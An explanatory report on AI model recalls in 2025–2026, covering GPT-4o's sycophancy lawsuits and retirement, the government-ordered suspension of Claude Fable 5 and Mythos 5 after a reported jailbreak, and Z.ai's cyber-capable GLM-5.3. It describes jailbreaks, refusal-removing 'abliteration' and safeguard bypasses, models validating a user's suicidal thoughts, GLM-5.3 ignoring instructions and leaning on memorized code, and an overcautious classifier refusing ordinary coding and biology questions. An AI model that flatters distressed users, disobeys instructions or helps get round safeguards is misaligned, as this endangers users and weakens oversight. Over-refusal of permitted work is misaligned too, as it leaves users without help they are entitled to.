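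IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports on a suit that Kristie Carrier filed on June 11, 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. Carrier alleges that OpenAI's "deliberate design decisions" led to Alice's suicide. According to the suit, ChatGPT validated Alice's suicidal thoughts and encouraged her to keep confiding in it, and OpenAI alerted nobody although she had expressed such thoughts about 41 times. Earlier complaints allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o one day before a Google event. Florida also sued OpenAI and Altman the same month, alleging that they had concealed serious risks.

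According to Ekonomist's Turkish report *GPT-4o güncellemesi OpenAI'ın başını yaktı*, OpenAI said it was deeply saddened by Alice Carrier's death, was reviewing the suit and was continuing to improve its safeguards with mental health experts. Ekonomist counted 12 other suits in the same court proceeding, while IBTimes UK counted at least 18.

These are all allegations, and few depend on the version that OpenAI rolled back. Carrier's complaint covers a period beginning in January 2024, four months before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and Alice died two months after the rollback. If the families are right about GPT-4o, most of the harm came from versions that OpenAI kept.

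### Removed in August, restored within days

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI presented this as an upgrade, so it was strictly a retirement, not a recall. But GPT-5 was also less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI had listed reduced unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so the switch did much of what a fuller rollback might have done in April.

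Experts mostly agreed that the new model was safer. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Many users wanted the old model back. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person who used the model in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow".

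Other users, who were paying customers, objected mainly to OpenAI choosing their model for them. Lai found that posts describing the removal as coercive were associated with demands for rights and consent, which suggests OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by keeping GPT-4o as an option for a while.

The posts cannot show how many ChatGPT users minded the change, because they came from only 381 accounts, people write for an audience on social media, and those who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. People who were not English speakers were upset too. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes, in translation, a Japanese user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" and reported crying all morning.

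OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It later explained that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

In September, after the model was restored, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model mid-conversation if the subject became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. This was a sensible compromise on safety grounds, since people could keep GPT-4o for brainstorming while a safer model handled a crisis. But people who valued GPT-4o as a confidant were likely to lose it in the conversations they cared about. Wu records that such changes became part of the dispute.

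OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to these users. In October, Turley told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT behave more like GPT-4o for people who wanted that.

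### Retired in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000 people, although the number on any given day would have been lower. The percentage also appears to be a share of all users, including free ones. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, so most users could not have chosen it. The share must have been higher among those who had access.

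This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days by Wu's count, 451 of them as the default. Users protested again, and Wu collected 61,846 posts under the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Users had two weeks' notice and better substitutes than in August, and many had already stopped using GPT-4o.

Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. Four days later, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version ChatGPT's users had grown used to, leaving developers with only the older fixed versions.

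### Why people fought to keep a faulty model

Nobody campaigned to save HH. Jang said that some people liked its chatty, emoji-filled style, but it had been out for less than a week and almost nobody had built anything around it. OpenAI met far more resistance when it withdrew GPT-4o itself in August, even though the replacement was more capable. By then, people had used GPT-4o for more than a year. They had learned which prompts worked, and some talked to it every day.

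This makes it hard to say what counts as a substitute. GPT-5 could replace GPT-4o for writing code, and was probably better at it, but a higher score on a mathematics test was irrelevant to someone who wanted a particular manner of conversation. Wu concludes that users may not find a newer version an effective replacement, and that developers should consider this before retiring a model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, suggests that the protests were a grief reaction rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. It also mentions a researcher's warning that attachment to a model can itself be a safety concern because it leads people to oppose withdrawing it. Grief explains many of the posts but not the complaints about disrupted work, and grieving people can still be right that a product suited them better.

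The warning about attachment still matters because sycophancy, unlike most faults, can please some of the users it affects. When Galactica invented references, the people who noticed wanted Meta to fix it. When users like the fault, waiting makes it harder to correct, and both protest and a lack of complaints are weak evidence about whether the developer should withdraw the model.

OpenAI had foreseen the problem years earlier. In 2020, its staff studied Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on an OpenAI model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Their distress alone is a reason to withdraw such a model carefully. Nobody has measured how many people were seriously harmed by losing GPT-4o, so that harm can't be compared with whatever harm GPT-5 prevented.

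OpenAI now gives longer notice of some retirements. In May 2026 it announced a 30-day wind-down for GPT-4.5 and a 90-day one for o3. Longer notice is kinder to users, but it is practical only when the old model is safe enough to leave running. If a developer finds a dangerous fault in a model that people rely on, it may have to choose between withdrawing the model without warning and keeping it available with restrictions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o from September.

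## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended worldwide in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and switched both off for every customer three days later. The US government had ordered it to keep them from foreign nationals after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from June 26. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier. In the earlier cases the developer chose to act, but Anthropic carried out this recall while publicly arguing that there was no good reason for it.

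### Three days from release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic claims in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix flaws in important software. The public got Fable 5, whose classifiers block a wide range of cybersecurity requests. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5.

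The Amazon researchers got past them at least partly. They had Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the administration on Thursday, June 11, after officials asked for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which summarises reporting by Politico.

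On Friday the White House tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Officials told Politico that they had trouble reaching Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said Amodei joined the discussions about 75 minutes after officials first contacted him. Amodei argued over three calls that the government had misunderstood the problem.

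The order came that evening in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He gave no reason for the restriction, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, Outlook Business reported. By midnight the company had disabled both models for everyone, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank.

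The government learned of the jailbreak, if that counts as a fault, two days after release. The shutdown took only hours, but it was imprecise. Anthropic could have tightened its classifiers or sent every cybersecurity request to an older model, but neither step would have satisfied an order about who could use the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too, and knew that Anthropic could comply only by removing it for everyone.

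Anthropic's other models stayed available, as did Mythos Preview, a version of Mythos that the company had limited to about 200 organisations. A week after the shutdown, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two American firms, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, had confirmed they still had it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which may explain why the preview stayed available, but Anthropic did not explain publicly how it decided who could keep it.

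### Whether the shutdown was necessary

Anthropic mainly argues that the Amazon researchers could have got everything Fable 5 gave them from other models. When it tested other models on the material in Amazon's report, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the one exploit demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If that is right, an attacker could get the same help by downloading an open-weight model, and no order to Anthropic could prevent it.

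More than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar case in an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

These tests cover only what Amazon's researchers demonstrated. Officials also had to worry about what someone might get by pushing the same method further, and researchers who report a jailbreak have little reason to continue once they have shown that it works. Anthropic also chose the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It had filed confidentially for an initial public offering a few weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

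The government's case is harder to set out, because the Commerce Department declined to comment and other officials gave several different reasons:

- David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. In his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the order was a reluctant last resort (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).
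- An unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps for a few weeks. That would be a reason to delay a model of this ability even if its safeguards were sound.
- Others complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered on June 2. But participation was supposed to be voluntary.
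- One report held that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised it.

The way the government ended the suspension fits Sacks's explanation best. It allowed Mythos 5 back first, for selected organisations, and allowed Fable 5 back only after Anthropic added a filter against the reported jailbreak. This makes sense if officials mainly feared that the public could reach Mythos-level abilities through Fable 5.

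Officials also had some reason to take the warning seriously, because it came from a company that would lose money if Anthropic did badly, and because Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Amodei said in 2023 that a jailbreak could one day be a matter of life or death, according to The Decoder. A government that learns on Thursday that such a jailbreak may exist cannot determine its extent by Friday evening.

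Still, the evidence that emerged afterwards favours Anthropic. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's June 30 announcement, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, mentioned two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 but described no danger that the work had uncovered. A pause of a few days to check Amazon's report would have been easy to defend, but the public evidence does not justify nearly three weeks, especially as Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout.

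Some critics doubted that safety was the real motive. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. However, the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models two weeks later. It also lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, though it could have kept them if it had been determined to ruin the company.

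### The new classifier

Before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its classifiers have to sort requests into harmless, harmful and ambiguous ones. A request to find a vulnerability is often ambiguous, because it could come from a defender who wants to fix the flaw or an attacker who wants to exploit it. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block ambiguous requests and many that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model.

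A jailbreak can get past the classifiers without unlocking dangerous help. Anthropic considers Amazon's finding a minor jailbreak of this kind because, in its view, the method gave access to routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked only as a precaution. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one kind of harmful help, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of it. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though it expects that someone eventually will.

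Over about two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) credits this figure to CAISI, but Anthropic's post does not.

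A 99% block rate would be weak protection against someone who could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. But Anthropic says the answers that slip through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker, and a host can notice an account that sets off the same filter dozens of times. The figure also covers only one technique, and nobody can calculate a block rate for jailbreaks not yet invented.

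The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and Anthropic has not published how many. Days after Fable 5 returned, users complained that it had become more restricted in coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI. (Ng sits on Amazon's board, as the article discloses.) Anthropic promised to refine the classifier in the following weeks.

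The patch did not strictly require the shutdown, because a host can train a filter while the model is running and then switch it on for everyone at once. The shutdown kept anyone from using the jailbreak on Fable 5 in the meantime. How much that helped depends on who is right in the dispute over Kimi K2.7 and the other models, none of which got the new filter.

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

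- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same method helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and how many attempts it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can find the method.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The government might well have disagreed about the second. A scale would have given both sides something specific to test, though it would not have ended the argument. If the first criterion were used alone, fewer jailbreaks of hosted models would seem serious as open-weight models improved, even while the total danger grew.

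### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Commerce relied on an "is informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking. The department's rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The model weights fit this rule best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein points out that a control on them would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

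Users receive only text from the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this access as a release of the model's technology. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that Commerce issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

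The government's best reply is probably that selling Fable 5's answers comes close to handing over the technology if a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of them, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

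On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little reason to rule on the order. The regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. That exemption seems to fit published weights better than a hosted model, so the law may give the government the least power over the models that are hardest to recall.

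### What customers lost

Most users lost little, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. As with Bing Chat in 2023, few people had come to depend on it. Anthropic described it as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but that figure includes everyone who could use it, whether or not they needed it.

Security teams had more to lose. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and some were using it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government for *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that such companies had limited time to prepare before attackers could make full use of frontier models, and that the restriction shortened it. The suspension hurt security teams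 only in work that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not do. The executives' letter weakens its own argument here, because if Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding flaws, defenders could replace them about as easily as attackers could.

Gloster also thought keeping the models available only to Americans would have caused trouble, since technology companies employ many foreign engineers. A firm would have had to split its teams by nationality, and some staff would probably have looked for unofficial ways around the rule. Anthropic faced this problem itself, because the order barred its foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the fault. Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5 in his letter of June 26.

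McCann notes that businesses outside the United States had no remedy for the 19 days of the suspension. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait a little longer. Anthropic was still seeking the government's agreement to give Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners.

Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, advised businesses to write a second model into their contracts. This is sensible but costs money, because a company has to test its software on both models, and prompts that work on one often work less well on the other.

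### Government use of a developer's off switch

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to lead a developer to suspend general access to a model. The order was easy to enforce because Commerce did not have to find individual users. It sent one letter to the company, which shut off the models in every country that night.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints. The servers that run a hosted model are such a chokepoint, but Anthropic could use them only to cut off all users. If the maker of Kimi K2.7 had received the same letter, even from its own government, every downloaded copy would have kept running. The Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights of another model, GLM-5.2, while Fable 5 was still offline.

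A government that can order a recall could prevent serious harm when a developer finds a danger but won't act because withdrawal is expensive. Sacks described the June dispute as such a case. Anthropic accepts the principle. Days before the order, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

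Critics object to how the government used the power. It published no standard that Fable 5 had failed, and Anthropic had no hearing before the shutdown and no obvious way to appeal. Transformer concluded that Washington had created a licensing system for AI without admitting it, and that it was the worst kind because companies learned the rules only after release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted to Bloomberg Government that developers would spend their time pleasing officials instead of customers.

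Some of this began within two weeks. On June 26, the day Lutnick relaxed the rules for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its future models and their safeguards, and staff to help test them. These arrangements could well make releases safer, but they are only weakly voluntary, because a company that refuses could receive another letter.

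The plaintiffs, the experts and the company all wanted Commerce to use clearer rules or a different law. In July, after OpenAI agents hacked a technology company during a test, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. Rozenshtein had argued in June that if the federal government intends to switch models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

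A hospital in Germany that builds on a hosted American model now has to consider that the American government, as well as the developer, could cut off its access. It can reduce that risk by using a European model or by running open weights on its own machines. If many customers choose open weights, repeated shutdowns will push users towards models that nobody can recall.

### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

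On April 21, two months before the shutdown, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using Mythos Preview without authorization. Anthropic was then offering it to about 40 companies. The group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access credentials. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group combined the credentials with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they had apparently used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, and a source claimed they could also reach other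 unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's systems, which suggests that it learned of the problem from journalists. If so, its monitoring had missed regular use of its most closely guarded model since the launch, a poor result for a company whose safety case depends partly on watching how people use its models. But a user with valid credentials who builds websites looks much like a legitimate tester, and a group running cyberattacks might have stood out more.

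David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He added that if a Discord group had got in, China must have as well. The first claim is plausible, but the second is a guess for which he offered no evidence.

The group could send prompts to Mythos Preview, but despite the word "leaked" in the headline, no report suggests that anyone copied the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic found no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems. Anthropic could therefore end the group's use by closing off its access, which Meta could not do once LLaMA was on a torrent.

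It is less clear whether Anthropic closed the route. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access at the time of publication. In late April, Anthropic had not confirmed that it had revoked the access, according to VKTR, and VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* also described this as unclear. No later confirmation or date has been found. Anthropic very probably did cut the group off, since it had every reason to and could do so easily, but how long it took is unknown. The June shutdown doesn't show that the group lost access either, because it left Mythos Preview running for some of the organisations that already had it.

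## GLM-5.3, hosted for two weeks and then published in August 2026

Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, announced a language model called GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Z.ai held back the weights at first. Until it published them on August 25, eleven days later, Z.ai could have switched GLM-5.3 off for everyone, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 in June. The release intensified a dispute between companies that want to keep such models hosted and people who want users to have copies that nobody can take away.

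### GLM-5.2, published while Fable 5 was offline

Z.ai had published its previous model, GLM-5.2, without any such delay. CAISI (2026) dates the release to June 16, four days after the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, gives June 13. Either way, anyone could download GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence while Anthropic's customers waited for their models to come back.

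Sivesind reports that GLM-5.2 was about as good at finding software vulnerabilities as one of America's most restricted AI systems. CAISI tested a wider range of skills and placed its cyber abilities lower, level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw is often much easier than writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer. Security researchers also worried about the model's low price. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 rivalled the best generally available American models at multi-step tasks and cost roughly half as much to run.

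CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. The model resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that anyone running their own copy could get around the safeguards. CAISI finished this assessment on July 8, three weeks after the release, so the findings could help defenders prepare but came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish.

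### Eleven days under Z.ai's control

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Z.ai had it practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the result as an "emergent cyber capability" that developed faster than the company expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai wanted a model that could discover flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them.

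Z.ai said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Accounts differ on who could use the model during that time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a programme that admitted only selected security partners, in controlled environments. The DeepLearning.AI article lists subscriptions from $18 a month and API prices, which suggests that ordinary customers could use it. Perhaps the partners had fewer restrictions, but neither article says so.

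In both versions, Z.ai had a host's usual control over the model, including the ability to shut it down, and could still have decided not to publish it. After August 25, it had that control only over its own service.

In its announcement on X, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once it was published. The website traeai quotes the company as saying that the model's abilities created "clear dual-use risks" and that it was therefore releasing the model in stages. Z.ai presented the release as a gain for defenders overall. It launched a website disclosing more than 2,400 flaws that its GLM models had reportedly found, including some in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

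Eleven days is a short head start for defenders. Security partners can find many flaws in that time, but somebody then has to write each fix, and everybody who uses the software has to install it. Anthropic gave selected defenders a much longer lead with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's report on its Chinese competitor, reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before a comparable model became public. Most defenders were never in Anthropic's programme, though, and Z.ai's release gave all of them a strong tool.

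Z.ai also announced at the start when the delay would end. Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more accessible as people gain confidence in its safety, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Z.ai's release followed a schedule instead, and the weights came out three days early. Neither Axios nor DeepLearning.AI mentions a test result that would have stopped publication. A fixed delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it works as a safety test only if the developer is willing to cancel the release.

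Official testers published no assessment of GLM-5.3 during the two weeks when it was only hosted. CAISI's came out on September 17, more than three weeks after the weights. The British and American institutes seem to have worked faster on Kimi K3, completing a first test within eleven days. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released that model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still describes the weights as forthcoming.

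### What changed before publication

None of these accounts identifies a safeguard that Z.ai strengthened during the delay, and later tests suggest that the published model's safeguards were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Stronger refusals would probably not have lasted long. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also made an "abliterated" version of the model. Abliteration finds the pattern inside a model associated with refusing requests, then edits the weights to suppress it. The edited GLM-5.3 refused less and could still do most of its normal work.

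Z.ai might have achieved more by changing what the model could do. Since the improvement came from further training, Z.ai could have tried publishing a version without training on security tasks. That version would still have had some hacking ability, because a model that writes good code picks up some of it too, and users would have lost the defensive skills that Z.ai was advertising.

The clearest new restriction on GLM-5.3 is in its licence. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian technology firm, reports that the licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $10 billion over twelve months, including its affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers.

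This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud firms, through which many people would otherwise use a model this big. But those firms already check their customers and can close accounts. Smaller hosts are exempt, and someone using rented servers to plan an attack would not ask for a review.

Z.ai published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the ordinary MIT licence, without the condition. It apparently released Flash's weights before the full model's, since DeepLearning.AI describes Flash's as released and the full model's as due. By September 2, noze counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. One set of compressed copies of the full model, made by the company Unsloth, had 74,544 downloads by then. A later version of the model's Hugging Face page lists 37 compressed versions and three that other people had trained further.

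### How well GLM-5.3 attacks software

Z.ai's own results drew most of the early attention, particularly a score of 84.5% on CyberGym. This benchmark gives a model the source code of real programs with known vulnerabilities and asks it to trigger them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test the harder job of developing working attacks. The model card includes these results:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
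|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, shorter time limit) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |

GLM-5.3's first place on CyberGym means little because its lead over Fable 5 is only 0.7 points. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, so chance alone would typically move a score by about one percentage point. On the two exploit benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scores far above its predecessor and well below the American models.

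The model card describes its methods in unusual detail, which helps outsiders check it. According to noze, Z.ai does not say it measured the American models' ExploitGym results itself. Z.ai also adjusted the time limits for each model's speed, so they are not actual clock hours.

Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself, using vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. The headline of *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) is based on this result. However, Mythos Preview was Anthropic's April model, and in Z.ai's own table Anthropic's June model is well ahead of GLM-5.3.

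The other experiments in Anthropic's report are more worrying. In one session Kumari describes, researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It found several and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a person's computer when they visited a malicious webpage. In another test, Flash used public information about two known flaws, one of them a recently disclosed Chrome vulnerability, to write a working exploit that combined them. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. People who install updates promptly are fairly safe from attacks on known flaws, but attackers who can write exploits this cheaply will succeed against more of those who don't.

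The DeepLearning.AI article had suggested in August that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. It cited the joint test of Kimi K3, which could not run code of its choice on the target in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20 with their safeguards off. That was a reasonable point about Kimi K3, but Anthropic's 50 successes make it a poor guide to GLM-5.3.

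Irregular, an AI security company, published an independent test of GLM-5.3 in late October, using 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

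Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what was changed, but that would not help it find a flaw that had always been there, so tests with planted flaws probably overstate how good models are at finding real ones. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code in the same way.

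In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. People who run their own copies have to watch for this themselves.

### The argument over publishing such models

On August 17, when Z.ai had not yet published the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In a report on September 29, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 itself but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours a more cautious approach to open models, according to Newsroom America, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more of them.

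Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain financially if a cheaper competitor looks dangerous, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run their own models. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims. Independent tests broadly support Anthropic's claims about GLM-5.3's abilities, and CAISI also judged the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

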